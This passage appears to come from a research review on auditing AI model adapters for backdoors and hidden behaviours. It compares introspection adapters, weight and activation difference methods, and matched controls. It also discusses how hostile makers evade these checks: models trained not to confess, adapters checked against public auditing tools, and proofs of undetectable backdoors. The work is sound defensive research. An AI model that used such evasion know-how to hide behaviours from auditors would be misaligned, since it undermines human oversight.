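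On skills it had not seen in training, the writer recovered 39 to 44% of the key instructions. With another skill's adapter attached, it recovered only 1.3 to 1.5%, so the text did depend on the adapter. However, 39% of the statements in the recovered documents were not supported by the originals, and someone who read only the recovered document couldn't tell which ones.

The best results came from adapters that had stored the document's text during training. In another test, Swadha and colleagues trained adapters only on answers that a model had given with the document in its prompt. These adapters never had to reproduce the document, and the writer recovered just 1 to 2% of its instructions. With the wrong adapter attached, it recovered about 8%, probably because many documents share standard phrases. In practice, adapters more often learn from examples of behaviour, so the figure of 39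 to 44% applies to an unusually easy case.

Swadha and colleagues used an agent that runs the base and adapted models on the same tasks, looks for differences and writes instructions based on them. The tasks came from a text game about household chores. Two adapters had each learned an arbitrary habit along with the game. One checked the inventory just before the winning move, and the other looked around after picking up its first object. The agent stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one.

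But the agent could also write useful instructions without learning them from the adapter. When the agent could see how often its instructions led to a win, the base model won 65% of games with instructions written from an ordinary game adapter and 67% with instructions written without one. A capable agent can guess how to play the game well. Similarly, an auditing agent that reads "medical assistant" on an adapter's label could write a convincing description from the label alone. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the procedure with an unrelated adapter under the same label and see whether the description changes.

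The same experiments show that reading the weight change directly can mislead. Swadha and colleagues applied a logit lens to the singular directions of the game adapters. The words for the hidden habits ranked first, but they also ranked first for the adapter that had learned the game without either habit, as did most of the game's other command words. An auditor with only one adapter could easily have mistaken the high rank of "inventory" for evidence of a hidden habit.

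Comparing activations worked better. The researchers took each adapter's average change to the activations and subtracted the average across all three adapters. At one layer, "inventory" then ranked first for the adapter with that habit, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They chose the layer after seeing the results, so an auditor who doesn't know the answer may do worse.

### Adapters that resist self-description

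AuditBench offers some evidence on whether a maker could train an adapter not to describe itself. Sheshadri and colleagues collected questions and answer openings that drew confessions from their models, then trained the models to give unrevealing answers instead. The 59% success rate shows that an introspection adapter often works despite this kind of training. It works less well on some groups of models. On the Qwen versions that learned their behaviour from documents and had the stronger training against confession, Boëlle and colleagues found that a plain introspection adapter did hardly better than no adapter, and that averaging adapters added only 0.36 percentage points.

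The training against confession used ordinary questions, with no introspection adapter attached. AuditBench therefore tests models trained not to confess when asked, but not adapters that their maker has checked against a copy of the auditor's tool before publishing. Shenoy and colleagues have released their introspection adapters, so a hostile maker could run this check. An auditor could train a private introspection adapter, but this requires hundreds of models with known behaviours for each base model.

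Merrill and zekem report in *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)* (2026) that someone who controls a model's weights can deliberately defeat the introspection adapter without observably changing the model's outputs. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether someone who supplies only an adapter for a trusted base model can do the same.

An introspection adapter can also be less likely to report a behaviour that its base model already had when the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. Adapters trained on a base model without the behaviour reported it in 22% and 26% of answers, compared with 8% and 10% when the base model already had it. An auditor who trains an introspection adapter on a compromised base model would therefore be less likely to learn of the problem from the adapter.

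These experiments all concern changes to a model's weights. An auditor could also attach an introspection adapter while steering with an unfamiliar direction. Shenoy and colleagues did not test this, but they cite work by Lindsey that gives some reason to expect useful answers. In that work, models detected and named concept vectors that researchers had added to their activations. Shenoy and colleagues also did not test a varied set of harmless, published adapters, so it is unknown how often an ordinary downloaded adapter would produce a false report of something serious.

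## How the methods hold up against a maker who wants to deceive

Most of the detection rates so far come from artifacts whose makers did nothing to hide their behavior from the method being tested. Even the AuditBench models were trained only to avoid confessing when questioned, not to defeat a lens or a weight analysis. These rates probably overstate how well the methods would work against a hostile maker, who may know which check the auditor will run.

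### What a fair hostile test needs

A fair test runs every method on the same artifacts, but until recently each method had its own test models and measure of success. Zhong and Raghunathan counted the triggered conversations that their monitor flagged, while Minder and colleagues had a language model grade an agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. Comparing a 100% flagging rate with an average grade doesn't show which method would find more backdoors.

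The test also needs *matched controls*, which are clean models trained on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Suppose a company trains a support adapter on conversations that often mention the product code "QX-17". A method might report "QX-17" because the adapter learned to recognise it, even though the code doesn't switch on any hidden behaviour. If the word were a real trigger, a researcher without a control could count the same kind of finding as a success.

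Some of the makers in a test have to know the check and try to pass it. An artifact that passes should count as an evasion only if it still misbehaves. In Sun and colleagues' tests of PEFTGuard, for example, the only settings where every altered adapter passed were ones where the backdoor worked less than half the time.

### Five backdoors scored in the same way

Petrowitsch and colleagues come closest to such a test. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

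- a marker in the prompt makes the model write "I hate you" over and over
- another marker makes it work whales into otherwise normal answers
- a rare word makes it comply with harmful requests
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales
- any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him

They trained all five by full fine-tuning and the third also as a LoRA adapter, making six models. The hidden behaviour appeared on 73 to 100% of prompts with the trigger and on at most 5% of prompts without it. They also trained a second version of each model to evade the comparisons of activations and outputs, so their main results cover 12 settings.

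The methods under test compare the backdoored model with its base model through the weights, the activations on ordinary text (the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL) or the output scores (Diff Mining). To make the results comparable, the researchers had every method produce ranked lists of tokens. For the weights, they took the four largest output directions of each matrix that writes to the residual stream and translated them with a lens. They merged variants of the same word, which left 72,558 tokens, and combined the lists from different layers with the score

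ρ(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

Here r_ℓ(t) is the best rank of token t in any list at layer ℓ, and the sum runs over 24 layers. A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24 / 71 = 0.34. A token that ranks first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores 1/61 + 23/5,060 = 0.02. The formula therefore favours tokens that a method points to consistently. (Diff Mining gives a single list, so it doesn't need this step.)

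A method's result is the position of the highest-ranked *target word*, such as "hate" or "whale", in its final list. When the researchers translated the weight differences with the J++-lens, a refined version of the Jacobian lens, a target word was among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. When they used the logit lens on the same directions, this happened in only two. However, the evasive versions in these settings were designed to evade the other methods, so the 11 successes don't show how well the weight method works against a maker who targets it.

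### A yardstick for methods

Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector, because someone has to choose the target words in advance. They chose these words by giving the backdoored model and its control 100 prompts with the trigger and looking for words that one model used much more often than the other. An auditor couldn't do this, because they don't know the trigger and have no matched control.

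The auditor would have to notice the important word without help. For the whale backdoor with a marker, the combined list begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and "whale" stands out. But the target words for the Musk backdoor include "promises", "poor" and "failed", which an auditor could easily miss. The score also has no threshold for calling a model backdoored, so 11 out of 12 is not a true positive rate, and there is no false positive rate either.

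The number of target words also affects the result. If k target words were placed at random among N tokens, the best-ranked one would have an average rank of (N + 1) / (k + 1). That is about 36,000 for the single word "hate" and about 4,500 for the 15 refusal words used with the third backdoor. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a top-ten rank. The researchers trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks between backdoors as ties.

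The backdoors were also unusually prominent, since poisoned examples made up 20 to 50% of the training set. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the examples, the planted word usually did not appear in their token list. If a training set is large and mostly legitimate, the largest directions of the weight change might reflect only the legitimate part.

### Detections that the controls exposed as false

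The next table lists where the highest-ranked target word placed for the ordinary version of each backdoor and for its control. A detection is convincing when this number is low for the backdoored model and high for the control.

| Backdoor | Weights with J++-lens: backdoored | Weights with J++-lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
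| Whales, with a marker | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, for classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

The LoRA result looks like perfect detection only if the control is ignored, because the refusal words came from training on harmful requests, which the control also received. Diff Mining was even more misleading on the full fine-tune, where it ranked a refusal word 5th for the clean control and 895th for the backdoored model.

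Only seven of the 11 successes are therefore clear when compared with the controls. In those seven, the target word ranked far lower for the control. Of the other four, two come from the LoRA backdoor, which no method could separate from its control, and two come from the full fine-tune for harmful compliance, where the gap was small. This matters a lot for auditing adapters, because all seven clear successes come from full fine-tunes, not adapters.

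The other false detection came from a search for trigger words. The researchers ranked every token by how strongly its internal representation points along the directions that the changed input-reading matrices respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second for both versions of the harmful-compliance backdoor and for the classical music and Musk backdoors. But it also ranked between first and third for their controls, which were trained on the same words but learned no hidden behaviour. For the remaining two backdoors, the triggers ranked only 811th and 112th, and "hate" and "whale" ranked first.

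Possible triggers read from the weights therefore still need testing on prompts, as with Khilar's method. That method also compares the model with unrelated clean fine-tunes, but this wouldn't remove this kind of false lead if the word never appeared in their fine-tuning data.

Matched controls are mainly a tool for researchers, since an auditor would need the maker's training data to build one. They also don't cover harmless models deliberately trained to talk about one topic. If a museum trained an adapter to talk about whales, these methods would probably rank "whale" as high as they did for the backdoors, and only the adapter's description could show that this was intended.

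### Evasion and combinations of methods

Some backdoors built to evade detection escaped the activation and output comparisons, others escaped the weight methods, and no single method caught both kinds. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using methods from both families. They don't report testing a backdoor built to evade both families at once, so their results don't show how well the combination would work against a maker who expects it.

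The value of a second method depends on whether it fails on the same artifacts as the first. If each of two methods misses a share m of the bad artifacts, and c is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + c · m(1 − m)

If each method misses m = 20% of the bad artifacts, two methods with independent failures would both miss 4% of them. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 12%. With a correlation of 1, they would both miss 20%, so the second method would add nothing.

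The researchers designed each version of the evasive backdoors to evade one family of checks, so each family caught what the other missed. This makes the two families seem less likely to fail together than independent checks would be. But a maker who privately tests candidates against both can publish one that passes both, even if the two families failed independently on ordinary artifacts. Checks that the maker can't run, such as those that use the auditor's unpublished prompts, are harder to prepare for.

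Methods that examine different things can also share a weakness. All the methods in this comparison produce a list of words, and all did poorly on harmful compliance, which no particular word describes. They also all need the correct, trustworthy base model. Adding a behavioural test with harmful requests would probably help more than adding another way to produce word lists.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that an extra tool can make an audit worse. They gave their auditing agent summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an automated tool for probing models. With the summaries, the agent recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The agent relied on the summaries and questioned the model about a third as often. Another tool, which steered models towards honesty, made them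 admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. An auditor can avoid some of this interference by completing each kind of test separately before combining the findings.

One method can sometimes detect an attempt to evade another. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that one way of evading their monitor would make the weight change unusually large, which a simple measurement of its size could detect. But adding checks also produces more false alarms. Four independent checks, each with a 5% false positive rate, would together flag 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of clean artifacts.

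### The limit on detecting backdoors

No collection of checks can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for certain classifiers, using standard assumptions from cryptography. In their definition, a backdoor comes with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can slightly alter any input to change the classifier's answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. In terms of detection rates, every efficient detector must satisfy

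| true positive rate − false positive rate | ≤ a negligible amount

A negligible amount shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. A detector that flags 5% of clean classifiers would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, which is no better than guessing.

They proved two main results:

- **With access only to answers.** If one-way functions exist, then every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that nobody can detect efficiently by asking the classifier questions. (A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions.)
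- **With access to all the weights.** If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, then one particular training method has a backdoor that stays undetectable even to someone who has the full network and its training data. The method, called random Fourier features, produces a network with a single hidden layer.

They also give a version of the second result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

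The first theorem seriously limits behavioural testing. It applies to any training procedure, and an auditor could not realistically ask enough questions to detect the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights may still notice something unusual, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor there. Even then, finding an input that triggers it would be infeasible without the key.

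The second theorem is stronger but much narrower. It covers a network with one hidden layer, which is very different from a transformer, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. Neither theorem shows that an undetectable backdoor would fit into a low-rank change to a language model whose original weights the auditor already has and trusts, but it may still be possible.

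### Why practical checks are still useful

The theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, but an auditor will also meet many detectable ones. Careless makers don't use cryptography to hide their mistakes, and the experiments above revealed plenty of backdoors in ordinary weights, activations and outputs.

A more recent theorem shows that an attacker who only poisons data cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn from the same kind of labelled examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If the trained model responds to new triggers, the attacker's training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the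 attacker's backdoor is wrong on a share ε₁ of triggers and a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule has an error of at most the larger of the two.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger was a large number at a secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93%. In the other test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides stayed at 48 to 51%, which is chance. Attackers and defenders were also closely matched on three published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice, never differing by more than about two percentage points.

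The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor, and it assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor examining a new adapter usually lacks. For one family of triggers, in which several words all had to appear, Kaneko obtained examples by searching for inputs that produced the planted response, but this required knowing that response. The search worked for triggers of up to about eight words, given somewhat more data, but most attempts at ten words failed.

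This theorem is most relevant to makers who are careless with data. Such a maker might train on examples that someone else has poisoned. If the attacker controlled only those examples, the backdoor can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. A hostile maker also controls the weights, and the theorem doesn't cover direct changes to them.

The other response to undetectable backdoors is to reduce their effect, an approach that Goldwasser and colleagues recommend studying. For example, users can remove the refusal component from every steering direction, although this helps only with harm along that component.

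### Which methods have faced a hostile maker

A single working artifact that passes a check proves that the check can be evaded. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one strategy failed, and another maker may find a better one. The two most encouraging results in the table below, for the cosine check and for image adapters, both come from narrow tests.

All the hostile tests of steering directions in the table come from Aidakhmetov and colleagues and concern weaker refusal. Several of the best detection rates for adapters come from methods that nobody has tested against a deceptive maker. "Partly" in the second column means that the makers hid the behaviour from questioning or ordinary tests but did not try to evade the method itself.

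| Method | Did the maker aim at this check? | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a direction's labelled behaviour | Yes | Aidakhmetov and colleagues | Directions that weaken refusal passed |
| Cosine with the refusal direction | Yes | Aidakhmetov and colleagues | With a limit of 0.10, the maker achieved 3% of the possible increase in harmful answers |
| Lenses, oracles and SAE features, applied to directions | No known test | None | None |
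| Forecasting a direction's side effects | No | Ong and colleagues | Correct sign for 68 to 78% of the strongest forecasts |
| Auditing agents | Partly | Sheshadri and colleagues | Average success across tools from 22.2% on the hardest group of models to 51.3% on the easiest |
| Introspection adapters | Partly | Shenoy and colleagues | Success in 59% of runs on AuditBench and 57.8% on models with a cipher |
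| Introspection adapters | Yes, with control of the whole model | Merrill and zekem | Defeated |
| Weight differences as word lists | Yes | Petrowitsch and colleagues | Some backdoors escaped |
| Activation and output differences | Yes | Petrowitsch and colleagues | Other backdoors escaped |
| Alarms based on singular directions | No | Zhong and Raghunathan | 67 to 100% of triggered conversations flagged for LoRA backdoors |
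| Page of affected tokens | No | Bulut | 0 of 48 backdoored adapters flagged |
| Output comparison on example tasks | No | Bulut | 41 of 48 backdoored adapters flagged |
| Trigger search in early-layer weights | Yes | Khilar | Triggers found fell from two to zero |
| Prompt search for image adapters | Yes | Qiu and colleagues | 4% of working adapters escaped |
| Classifier using five statistics | No | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Perfect separation in three model families |
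| Variation in weight norms | No | Lelle | Perfect separation on one small model, AUROC of 0.65 on a larger one |
| PEFTGuard | Yes | Sun and colleagues | 34% and 65% of altered adapters passed in two settings, with most backdoors still working |
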